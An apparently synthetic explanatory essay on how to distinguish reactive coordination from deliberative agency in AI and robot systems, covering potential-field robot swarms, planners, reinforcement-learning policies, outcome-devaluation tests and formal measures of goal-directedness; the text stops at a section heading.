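# How to tell reactive coordination from deliberative agency in AI systems

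## Reactive agents, deliberative agents and coordination without messages

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that takes in observations and produces actions, and a multi-agent system has several agents in one environment. Agents coordinate when their actions fit together better than they would if each agent's actions were chosen without regard to the others. Some agents follow a rule that ties what they currently sense to a response. Others deliberate, comparing possible courses of action by their expected consequences before acting. It is hard to tell the two apart from outside, and it has become harder as engineers have moved from writing such rules by hand to training them, because nobody can read a trained network like a program. Observers have to decide whether smooth joint behaviour is evidence of goals and autonomy in the agents or only of responses that happen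 to fit each other well.

Robots that have to spread out make the contrast concrete. Howard, Matarić and Sukhatme (2002), in *Mobile Sensor Network Deployment using Potential Fields*, simulated 100 mobile robots crammed into a single room on one floor of a large hospital. Each robot carries a laser that measures the distance and direction of anything within 4 metres, and a reflective beacon that lets the other lasers tell it from a wall. The program treats the robots as charged particles. Every neighbour and every obstacle pushes a robot away, with a force that falls off as the square of the distance, and the total force *F* sets the robot's acceleration:

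acceleration = (*F* − *ν* × velocity) / *m*

Here *m* is an imaginary mass and *ν* an imaginary friction, which drains energy from the system until all the robots stop. If somebody opens a door, the balance of forces changes and the robots start moving again. In 300 seconds the area in view grew from about 50 square metres to more than 500, and the robots were spaced surprisingly evenly, though Howard and colleagues write that "nowhere do we reason about coverage explicitly".

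Other teams get the same kind of result by working out who should go where, so the robots' final positions alone don't show whether they communicated. Simmons, Apfelbaum and colleagues (2000), in *Coordination for multi-robot exploration and mapping*, had exploring robots estimate how much new information each location would yield, then coordinated them to minimize the overlap in what they gained. Burgard, Moors and colleagues, in *Coordinated Multi-Robot Exploration*, likewise chose target points so that the robots explore different regions at the same time. Robots in this line of work exchange messages to keep two of them from heading for the same goal. Mandi, Jain and Song (2023), in *RoCo*, assigned a language model to each robot arm. The models take turns exchanging messages about what each arm can reach until one proposes a plan for all the arms.

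### Planners, layered robots and hybrids

Until the mid-1980s, most AI researchers assumed that a mobile robot needs a planner. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes the dominant design as having a planning system between the sensing and execution systems. Such agents are deliberative in the sense that Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) made standard in *Intelligent agents*: they contain an explicit symbolic model of the world and decide by logical, or at least nearly logical, reasoning over it.

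The best-known early planner was STRIPS, which Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971. It takes a description of the world, a goal, and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects. It then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal by matching the effects against it. The method failed on problems of even moderate complexity, and in 1987 Chapman published theoretical results suggesting that more refined planners would also be unusable when time was short.

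One answer was to limit how much the agent deliberates. In 1988 Bratman, Israel and Pollack described an architecture with separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. A filter discards any option that conflicts with the agent's current intentions, and the agent deliberates only about the rest. An intention in such a system is therefore a data structure that narrows what the agent has to consider. Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, credits Bratman with a good informal account of intentions. He describes Cohen and Levesque's attempt to formalise them as perhaps the best known, but thinks it has problems.

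Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, went further and removed the planner. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he divides a robot into parallel "activity producers", each of which connects perception directly to action and interacts little with the others. One of these layers avoids obstacles, and others perform more complex tasks. Robots built this way ran without supervision in ordinary offices. Wooldridge and Jennings call such an architecture reactive, meaning that it has no central symbolic model and does not use complex symbolic reasoning.

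Brooks denied that he rejected all internal models, though people often read him that way. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later historical study that borrows his title, quotes him as allowing partial models of the world while rejecting "explicit representations of goals within the machine". This narrower claim is more useful here because it distinguishes having some internal model of the surroundings from having an explicitly represented goal.

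A less famous strand of reactive work comes closest to the situation with trained agents. Rosenschein and Kaelbling let a designer state a top-level goal and rules for breaking it into parts, which a compiler then turned into a digital circuit. All the symbol manipulation happened at compile time. The finished circuit responds to its inputs within a guaranteed time and contains no symbolic expression of the goal. Behaviour can therefore serve a goal very precisely even if the goal was written down only in the designer's specification.

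Hybrids followed quickly. Ferguson's TouringMachines (1992) had a layer of situation-action rules for events that happened too fast for the other layers to handle, and a planning layer that used a library of partial plans to build routes to the agent's main goal. Bryson's *Where Should Complexity Go?* describes a related division of labour in which, when time allows, a slow, search-based planner creates the structures that a fast reactive system then runs.

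Current robots combine reactive and deliberative parts more freely, so you can't tell what kind of system one is from how its behaviour looks or from its most impressive component. In *LLM-Foraging* (2026), each robot follows a rule-based search routine and consults a language model at only three decision points, using only what it can observe locally. The robots in *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* (2026) look like a flock of birds obeying simple rules, yet each one repeatedly solves an optimisation problem over its own future path and sends the predicted path to its neighbours. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (2025) ran Boids, a classic flocking simulation, both as ordinary Python code and with a language model prompted separately for each rule. In Boids, each simulated bird keeps its distance from close neighbours, stays with the group and matches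 its heading. A language model that works out "move away from whoever is too close" is doing the job of a few lines of arithmetic.

Wooldridge and Jennings also supplied the most widely used checklist for calling something an agent at all. In their weak notion an agent has four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
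- social ability: it interacts with other agents through some kind of agent-communication language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes;
- pro-activeness: it does not only respond, but shows goal-directed behaviour by taking the initiative.

The hospital robots have autonomy and reactivity in this sense. They lack social ability because they have no language, and they lack pro-activeness because they move only when forces push them. The conversing arms arguably have all four properties. The checklist therefore separates the two teams, but it does so mainly through pro-activeness, which is the hardest property for an observer to verify because it requires a separate test of whether behavior is goal-directed.

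### Policies, memory and training

Work on learning agents has a more exact vocabulary. A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it has observed into an action, or into a probability for each action. In general it may use everything observed so far:

π(*a*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ)

which stands for the probability of action *a* at time step *t*, given the observations *o* up to that step. A reactive policy uses only the current observation:

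*a* = *f*(*o*)

A recurrent policy carries an internal state *m* from step to step, and so can make use of history:

*m*ₜ = *g*(*m*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), *a*ₜ = *f*(*m*ₜ)

An open-loop policy ignores what happens and acts by the clock:

*a*ₜ = *f*(*t*)

The hospital robots count as reactive if a robot's own speed is part of its observation, because the friction term depends on that speed.

These formulas restrict the inputs to a decision but not the computation that turns them into an action. A chess program that takes the current board as input, searches millions of continuations and returns a move fits *a* = *f*(*o*), yet it deliberates by any ordinary standard. A recurrent policy may use its memory only to keep track of an object that has gone out of view. Whether a policy has memory therefore doesn't show whether it plans.

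"Reactive" has another meaning that can mislead readers who move between fields. In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) use it for a strategy that responds to the other agent's action, and they note that control engineers and roboticists use it for a response to the state of the environment. A strategy that is reactive in the paper's sense can use the entire history of the interaction, while a reactive policy as defined above cannot.

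In reinforcement learning, engineers do not write *f* by hand. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward *r*, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so as to increase the expected total

E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …]

where the discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a cooperative team the designers usually give every agent the same reward, computed from what all of them did together, for instance the total area they cover. A change to one agent's policy then counts as an improvement only if it raises the team's number, given how the others currently behave. Over many rounds the policies grow to fit one another. A drawback is that a single shared number does not reveal whose action earned it.

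A common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, a second network, called a critic, receives the observations and actions of all the agents and estimates how much reward will follow. The algorithm uses these estimates to correct each policy. After training, the engineers discard the critic, and each policy runs on its own local observations, with no information shared between agents. Qi and colleagues point out that such training settles on a joint behaviour in advance, and each agent then follows its part independently. Two policies may have learned "you go left, I go right" only because they trained together. Such an arbitrary pattern is called a convention, and it may fail when one partner comes from a different training run.

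The reward shapes the policy from outside, much as the goal does in Rosenschein and Kaelbling's compiler. Deciding whether the trained network also represents the aim requires the philosophical and formal criteria of agency.

### What "without communication" leaves in place

Coordination without communication can mean that the agents have no message channel, that they cannot observe one another, or that nobody trained or programmed them together. Studies described as communication-free usually remove only the message channel.

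The hospital robots are typical. They send no messages, but each one continuously measures its neighbours' positions, and all of them run the same program. Bryson simulated 16 agents, loosely modelled on primates, that alternate between grooming and wandering. Even in the condition labelled "no communication", the agents know each other's locations. Some roboticists use different terms for systems with and without communication. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026), for example, reserves "decentralized" for systems whose agents lack direct communication and uses "distributed" for those that share knowledge, but neither term specifies what the agents can see.

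How much observation can do in place of messages is clear from a small problem in Qi and colleagues. Two identical robots stand in the middle of a corridor with one charging bay at each end, and each bay has room for one. If both run the same deterministic policy and see the same thing, they choose the same bay, every time. No amount of cleverness in *f* helps, because identical inputs give identical outputs. The proposed solution gives each robot a continuously changing number *z*, whose sign picks the bay, and lets it respond to the other robot's number:

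d*z*₁/d*t* = −3*z*₁ + 3 tanh(3(*z*₁ − *z*₂))

with the mirror image of this equation for *z*₂. The point where both numbers are zero is unstable. Any small difference between them grows until one settles near +1 and the other near −1, and the robots go to different bays. (If the two numbers start out exactly equal, the second term vanishes and both sink to zero, so the scheme does need some slight asymmetry to work on.) In the idealised version each robot receives the other's number directly, which is communication by another name. The version without communication has to estimate it from how the other robot moves.

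This is a fairly pure case of reactive coordination, since the robots divide up the bays without either of them representing the division or comparing plans. It also reduces the remaining dependence on shared training, because Qi and colleagues want an agent that can work with a partner it has not trained with. It does not remove that dependence entirely, since both agents still know in advance which joint outcomes count as acceptable, and each assumes that the other is aiming at one of them.

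### Three senses of autonomy, and three separate abilities

Autonomy also has several meanings. In the weak sense, an autonomous system acts without outside command, which is roughly what Wooldridge and Jennings require. In a stronger sense, it chooses the means to a given end. In the strongest, it sets its own goals. The hospital robots are autonomous only in the weak sense. The language models in Mandi and colleagues' experiments also choose means, since they decide which arm picks up what and in which order, but every prompt begins with a description of the overall task. Neither team sets its own goals. In press releases, "fully autonomous" nearly always has the weak meaning, but readers can easily assume the strongest.

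Planning, reflection and tool use are different things, though people conflate them when they talk about AI agents, partly because the harness around a modern language model often supplies all three. Planning means representing several future steps and using that representation to govern action. Reflection means assessing one's own earlier reasoning or actions and revising the plan accordingly. Tool use means employing an object or external program as a means to an end. STRIPS planned without reviewing its reasoning. A fixed rule that passes every sum to a calculator uses a tool without planning, and a program that checks a single answer and corrects it has a modest form of reflection without a plan.

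Mandi and colleagues tested versions of their system with parts removed, which shows some of this separation. Normally, software checks each proposed plan for unreachable positions and collisions, and sends the language models the reasons for any failure so that they can try again. In one variant, the experimenters withheld these reasons, so the models still proposed plans but had no feedback on which fault to correct. In another, they deleted the record of earlier rounds. The success rates below come from 20 runs per task with GPT-4.

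| Task | Full system | No feedback on failed plans | No record of earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a sandwich | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Sort cubes | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Sweep the floor | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Arrange a cabinet | 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Planning continues without feedback, though how much the loss of feedback matters depends on the task. Removing feedback does not hurt performance on sweeping the floor, but removing memory makes it collapse. On the cabinet task, performance is, if anything, better without memory. With 20 runs, the smaller differences mean little, but the difference between 0.95 and 0.00 is too large to be noise. The feedback comes from external checks, so the experiment measures the value of correction more than that of reflection in the full sense.

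A system can also deliberate at one level and execute blindly at another. Once a plan passes the checks, a conventional motion planner computes trajectories for all the arms together, and the arms carry them out open-loop, without new observations until the movement ends. A team can plan even if its members don't. *Multi-Robot Task Planning for Multi-Object Retrieval Tasks with Distributed On-Site Knowledge* (2025) avoids dialogue between robots, because the prompts grow too long, and has one parent language model break up the task and hand out the parts. Bryson would go further and not count such team members as agents. She argues that modules needing extensive real-time coordination are better treated as pieces of a single agent. On that view, a question about what "the agents" intend may have no answer until somebody has decided how many agents there are.

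## What would show that a system has goals

Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed criteria for having goals, and these criteria give different results even for very simple trained systems. One such system is a frozen reactive policy, *a* = *f*(*o*), whose parameters stay fixed after training. Suppose a reinforcement-learning algorithm has produced such a policy for a simulated mouse in a grid. The mouse smells which side the cheese is on and moves to that side. It has the goal of getting the cheese according to some of the criteria but not others.

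### Goals as good predictions and goals as needs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave one of the most permissive answers, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, you calculate from what it is made of. From the design stance, you assume it will work as its makers intended, which is how people predict an alarm clock without opening it. From the intentional stance, you credit the thing with beliefs and desires and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. For Dennett, a system you can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact to look for.

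The mouse easily meets Dennett's criterion, because "it wants the cheese and believes the cheese is on the left" predicts every move. But in this tiny grid, "it moves towards the smell" is just as short and also predicts every move, so talking about goals gains nothing over describing the design. In a large maze where the mouse reaches the cheese from hundreds of starting points, talking about goals is more useful because naming the goal is far shorter than listing the mouse's responses. The network could still be a reactive policy, though. Dennett's criterion tracks how much an observer gains by talking about goals, which depends on the variety of the environment as well as on the system.

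Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require much more in *Defining Agency* (2009). A system must distinguish itself from its surroundings (individuality), be the source of its activity rather than being driven entirely by its surroundings (interactional asymmetry), and regulate its interactions with the environment according to goals or norms (normativity). *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from this account but splits normativity into two requirements, having a norm and adapting behaviour to meet it.

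A bacterium that swims towards sugar fits this definition. It builds its own boundary, drives its own movement, and needs the sugar to go on existing, so in a sense swimming the wrong way is a failure for the bacterium itself. The trained mouse fits the definition poorly. A programmer decided where the mouse ends and the grid begins. Its movements come from its policy, so it arguably has asymmetry. But the norm belonged to the designer who wrote the reward, and once training is over, nothing goes better or worse for the network if it misses the cheese.

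A chess program that searches millions of positions deliberates, but it fails in the same way. The bacterium passes, although its mechanism may be close to a reflex. So this definition cannot separate reactive systems from deliberative ones, because it concerns where a system's norms come from and not how the system works out what to do.

### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists needed a test for animals that cannot report what they want. The Cambridge psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues made outcome devaluation the standard one: make a result worthless after training, then check whether the behaviour that produced it stops. Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), gave hungry rats two kinds of food pellet. One kind came only when the rat pressed a lever, and the other came regardless of what it did. The logic of the experiment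 has three steps:

1. The rat learns to press the lever for its pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats one kind of pellet and then receives an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill. After several such pairings it refuses that kind.
3. The rat gets access to the lever again, but pressing no longer delivers anything.

The last step, testing without pellets, is essential because if pellets still arrived, the rat could learn by trial and error that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. Pressing fades in all the rats when no pellets come, so the test depends on comparing the groups. Rats that had fallen ill after the earned pellets pressed less than rats that had fallen ill after the free ones. To press less for this reason, a rat has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing produces these pellets and that these pellets are bad. Adams reported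 the following year that rats with much longer training went on pressing at about the same rate after devaluation. Their pressing had become a habit, but an observer watching the lever during training could not have distinguished it from goal-directed pressing.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) reports that Dickinson and Cecilia Heyes drew on work of this kind to argue that only controlled laboratory tests can establish intentionality in animals. Seeing an animal walk up to food would not be enough by itself to show intentionality.

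Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) connected the two kinds of lever-pressing to two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner stores one number, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for the value of each action *a* in each situation *s*, and corrects it after every experience:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the situation that followed, the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there, *γ* is the discount factor and *α* sets the size of the correction. The stored number contains no record of which outcome earned it. A model-based learner instead stores where actions lead and what each outcome is worth, and works out the value when it has to choose. For a single step:

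*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *R*(*s*′)

Suppose the lever delivers a pellet nine times in ten and a pellet is worth 1. Both learners come to value pressing at 0.9. Illness then lowers a pellet's value to −1. The model-based learner's next calculation gives −0.9, so it stops pressing. The model-free learner still has a stored value of 0.9, which would fall below zero only after it pressed and received the bad pellets. That can't happen here because the disconnected lever delivers no pellets.

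An engineer can apply the same procedure to the simulated mouse by training it to fetch cheese, freezing the network, and editing the reward so that fetching cheese now loses a point. The mouse carries on exactly as before, so its behaviour is a habit by the psychologists' standard. Its behaviour can't change because the reward was an input to the training algorithm and never to *f*, and the policy's inputs are the same.

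The mouse's failure shows that its behaviour does not follow the designer's current reward, but not whether the network holds a goal of its own that training has fixed in place. The rat learned about the pellets by eating them and falling ill, whereas the mouse gets no information about the edit to the reward. Even a frozen network that planned routes to the cheese in its internal activity would keep heading for it, because the edit does not change whatever the network uses to rank outcomes.

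The mouse passes the test if the designer adds the goal to the inputs, so that *a* = *f*(*o*, *g*), where *g* is a label such as "cheese" or "water". When the label changes, the mouse turns round at once, with no further learning. But its policy is still reactive. A four-row table could store all its behaviour, with one row for each combination of goal and layout, and looking up a row doesn't involve comparing consequences. Passing the test therefore shows that the mouse is sensitive to goals, but not that it deliberates.

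The rats' success is stronger evidence because nobody had trained them to press less for food they had come to dislike. A comparable test of a network would withhold some combinations of goal and situation during training and try them afterwards. A lookup table built from the training cases would have no entry for these combinations. A network might still generalise correctly without planning, so even this test would not show which mechanism it used.

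### Systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also considers changes in which outcomes the actions bring about, and uses both kinds of change to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In the paper's examples, a firm that sets prices would charge something else if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is the perfect size to block a pipe would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so its effect on the flow is accidental.

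Their worked example is another mouse, this time in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right then gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten, the two figures swap and a cheese-seeking mouse should go left. They also swap if the cheese stays put and the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it did not choose. An experimenter makes such changes over many trials, long enough for the mouse to learn about them, and records whether its rule for choosing changes too.

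The method can also distinguish ends from means. In Kenton and colleagues' test, the experimenter stops a variable from having any of its usual effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, a mouse that wants cheese stops adjusting to the ice, while one that wants to be on the right-hand square for its own sake keeps adjusting.

Whether a frozen policy counts as an agent depends on whether the system is taken to include the process that produced it. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so they don't count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues also count reinforcement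 learning's training process as an agent, since it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but generally not the frozen policy that results.

So under this definition, the cheese-fetching mouse adapts if retraining is part of the system, but not if the system is only the file of fixed parameters. Both answers are correct. The choice between them can matter in practice. A company that retrains its recommendation model every week on fresh data runs a system that adapts over months, even though the model it serves on any given afternoon is fixed. Kenton and colleagues think that detecting goal-directed behaviour often requires including the process that created the system, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's compiled circuits fit that description well, because their goal existed only in the designer's specification.

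Freezing the parameters is not always decisive, though, because training can produce a recurrent policy that tries an action, detects an unexpected result and behaves differently for the rest of the run. A reactive policy can adapt to a change in its actions' effects only if that change shows up in what it currently observes.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out a difficulty with the method of Kenton and colleagues. The method requires labelling some variables as ordinary events and others as "mechanisms", meaning facts about how the events depend on one another, but the theory doesn't determine which label is right. If the cheese's position is labelled as an event, something the mouse smells on each trial, then the mouse has one unchanging rule and is not an agent. If the position is labelled as a fact about how the world works, the mouse's choices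 vary with it, so the mouse is an agent. The same problem arises for the mouse with a goal label among its inputs.

The method can also give the wrong number of agents. Kenton and colleagues tried it on a game in which a human and a robot share one utility, the quantity each tries to maximize. Their algorithm assigned all the decisions to a single agent. They consider this an error and hope to correct it, but it would happen with any team trained on a shared reward. Bryson, who would count closely coordinated modules as parts of one agent, might accept the result.

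### A measure of goal-directedness, worked through

MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better you can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues some utility *U* than by guessing at random. To do this they need a model of what a pursuer of *U* would do, including an incompetent one. In the simplest case, with one decision, the model gives each action a probability that grows with the utility *U* one can expect from it:

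πᵦ(*a* | *s*) = exp(*β* E[*U* | *a*, *s*]) / Σ exp(*β* E[*U* | *a*′, *s*])

The number *β* stands for competence. At *β* = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as *β* grows the best action takes over. Among all policies that achieve a given average utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing beyond the pursuit of *U*. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, picks the value of *β* that predicts the actual policy *π* best, and compares the prediction with a uniform guess among *k* actions:

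MEG(*π*) = max over *β* of E[ln πᵦ(*a* | *s*) − ln(1/*k*)]

E is the average over the system's actual behavior. If there are several decisions, their terms are added together. The result is in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm.

In the paper's example, a mouse has two moves and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With the best *β*, the model also predicts the cheese 80% of the time. Its average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a uniform guess would average ln ½ = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum.

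Suppose an agent on a grid can stay put or move in one of four directions. One action is best and the other four are equally useless. The agent takes the best action with probability 0.91 and each of the others with probability 0.0225.

- The best-fitting model matches these probabilities exactly. (If the best action is worth 1 and the others 0, this happens at *β* ≈ 3.70.)
- Its average log-probability is 0.91 ln 0.91 + 0.09 ln 0.0225 ≈ −0.086 − 0.341 = −0.427.
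- A uniform guess scores ln(1/5) = −1.609.
- The difference is about 1.18 nats, out of a maximum of ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

By this measure the agent is strongly goal-directed, but the calculation used no information about it except five probabilities. A handwritten rule that took the marked action 91% of the time and otherwise picked one of the rest at random would also score 1.18. So would a program that searched ten moves ahead and occasionally made mistakes. The measure therefore can't show whether a system is reactive or deliberative. MacDermott and colleagues don't claim that it can, since they set out to measure how well goals predict behaviour.

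The score is easy to misread in two ways. An agent that always avoids the cheese scores the same as one that always fetches it, because *β* can be negative. The score also grows with the number of decisions, so ten independent choices like the one above would give 11.8 nats out of a possible 16.1, even though the agent would be no more single-minded.

The small experiments in the same paper show how much the score depends on the choice of *U*. An agent moves on a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top, a goal in the top right corner, and a wind that sometimes blows it an extra square up. MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to four. At each size they scored the best possible policy twice, once against the actual reward and once against the best-fitting utility that a small neural network could find for the behaviour.

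| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best-fitting utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Every policy here is optimal, yet the score for the actual reward falls by about half. When many policies would do well, doing well is less of a sign that a system is aiming at anything. The score in the last column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and so looks as if it wanted only those. (In the first row the search found a slightly worse fit than the true reward, which can happen because the method guarantees only a lower bound.)

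If almost any sensible behaviour would succeed at a task, a team's success is little evidence that the team was pursuing the task's goal.

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge other limits. If you score a deterministic policy on its own actions and have enough freedom in choosing *U*, it always gets the maximum, so measuring a language model's goals by its text output would tell you very little. If you leave out the variable the system is actually steering, the score is misleadingly low. Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different parts of the environment.

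### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard think that such measurements show how well a formal model fits a system, and that goal-directedness has no objective measure. Some of their objections use strange cases, such as placing the mouse in a grid with no cheese, or replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. A mouse moving at random then does as well as any mouse could, so nothing distinguishes it from a mouse pursuing its goal.

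The formula handles these cases better than Rajcic and Søgaard allow. If every action leads to the same utility, the model πᵦ is uniform for every *β* and the score is zero for every policy. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that the score is zero for any utility the system can't affect. They treat the score as a measure of evidence, so a zero means that the situation provides no evidence about whether the system has the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether this result covers the black hole depends on how one formalises "affecting" a utility. That's fair, but an experimenter who wants to test whether a system pursues cheese can always put some in the grid.

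Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to hunger, and each of these goals predicts the same run. A theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* implies that if the mouse affects its hunger only by reaching the cheese, it must score at least as high for reaching the cheese as for ending its hunger, so the score cannot show that the cheese is only a means. Devaluation experiments can, since a mouse that wants food should lose interest after a large meal, but each experiment separates only the possibilities that somebody has thought of. Observations of people also cannot settle every question about what they want, though a few well-chosen ones rule out a lot.

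The multi-agent objection is the most relevant to coordination. Rajcic and Søgaard place two mice in the grid. Each smells the cheese, sees what the other decides, and decides at the same moment. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which the mathematics behind the measure does not allow. Game theory offers ways around this by looking for an equilibrium in which neither mouse could do better by changing only its own behaviour, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions. The problem is harder still if the mice reason about each other, because when one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell.

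The objection has a decent answer for trained teams. Simulators run in steps, and an agent usually sees where the others were a moment earlier, so giving each step its own entry in the diagram removes the loop. If the partners' policies are frozen, they are also part of the environment, as predictable in principle as the rest of it, and a single agent can be scored in the ordinary way. That score applies to the agent with those partners and may change if the partners do. The objection still fully applies to agents that are learning from one another or that model one another's reasoning, because there is no fixed background to measure them against.

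Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that one can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to tell from the raw parameters which task a network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take so many forms in the parameters that no common signature exists. But their experiment concerned parameters, so it provides little evidence about a network's activity while it runs, which the probes in later cases measure. As further support, Rajcic and Søgaard cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice working through a sequence of goals have brain cells that track progress towards the next goal. This suggests that an animal can reach a goal without an explicit representation of it.

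Their position is milder than their title suggests. They accept that these measures could be used as one tool among others, provided the assumptions are stated openly. They prefer to watch agents in realistic simulations and record features such as persistence, without first deciding what the agents' goals are.

Abel and colleagues go further and argue that any statement about agency is relative to a frame of reference. They apply this argument to each condition from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. One can draw a system's boundary around a whole network or around only its last few layers. Whether the system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables one includes, as Kenton and colleagues also point out. Any behaviour fits some goal, so even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can be described as aiming for 20 degrees. A fixed policy, such as the frozen reactive policy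 discussed earlier, is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if adaptation requires changing the response to the same input.

Nearly all of this is compatible with objective answers. A passenger on a train is objectively at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track. Likewise, once researchers specify whether retraining counts as part of the system, an experiment can determine whether the system adapts when the effects of its actions change. Because the answer can depend on the frame, researchers should state the frame along with the result. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest, following Dennett, choosing frames by how well they predict and explain, so the choice isn't arbitrary in the usual sense. They describe their argument as purely philosophical so far and leave a formal definition of frames to later work.

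### Agency in degrees

Some philosophers recognize more than one form of agency rather than drawing a single dividing line. Patrick Butlin, in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024), argues that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those which search forward through a model of their environment are capable of something more, which can reasonably be called acting for reasons. This distinction roughly matches the one between model-free and model-based learning. Because his case for minimal agency rests on learning from interaction, it supports calling the mouse an agent during training much more strongly than after it is frozen.

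Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024), describes a system by a profile of five properties: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the surrounding world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A system can be high on some and low on others. The trained mouse would get some credit for goal-directedness and, because it acts without supervision, for autonomy, but none for planning, as far as its behaviour shows.

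A more recent scheme divides things up more finely. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a paper that they revised in July 2026, list seven capacities:

- representation of the environment, of the system's own state and of the behaviours open to it;
- goal-directedness, which means having or acquiring goals and directing internal resources at them;
- expectation, which means assigning expected values to those behaviours;
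- decision-making on the basis of such values or other criteria;
- planning and self-monitoring;
- learning from the gap between what the system expected and what happened;
- autonomy, which they define as exercising the other six without outside control.

Chai and Railton rank a motion-sensitive light switch lowest in agency because it has little beyond a fixed set of responses. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and checks the dust level ranks somewhat higher. The frozen mouse falls between the two. It responds to its surroundings and runs without a human operator, but it cannot learn, and nobody can tell whether it represents expected values without examining the network. They also note that people still supply most of the goals of current AI systems, which can choose only sub-goals and plans. They don't think this disqualifies the systems as agents, though animals, including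 people, can also revise their final goals.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that autonomy and goals alone are not enough to define agency. They require actions that are grounded in the system's own beliefs and desires, that follow rationally from its model of the world, and that an observer can explain by those internal states. A frozen reactive policy fails this standard unless someone finds such states inside it. The standard is demanding for trained networks in general, and it suits the systems they favour, in which designers write the beliefs and preferences explicitly as probabilities.

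*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) instead uses five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and consistency over time. It collects existing tests for each.

### Seven claims to test separately

Much of the disagreement over the mouse comes from treating several questions as one. The claims below need different evidence, and only some of them may be true of a given system.

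- It uses its observations. Performance should fall when an experimenter removes or scrambles what it sees.
- It uses memory. Performance should fall when an experimenter erases its internal state, because a network can have a memory and ignore it.
- It responds to changed outcomes. Its behaviour should change when a result loses its value or an action has a new effect, and the tester has to say how the system could learn of the change and whether retraining is allowed.
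- It adapts to new partners. It should still coordinate with agents from a different training run, or learn to do so.
- It represents future steps. Something in its internal activity should correspond to moves it has not yet made, and altering that activity should alter the moves.
- It revises its plan. When events contradict the plan, the later steps should change in a way that fits the new information.
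- It sets its own goals. It should pursue an end that no reward, instruction or designer supplied, and that is not simply a means to one that they did.

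## Three simulated drones that spread out over three landmarks

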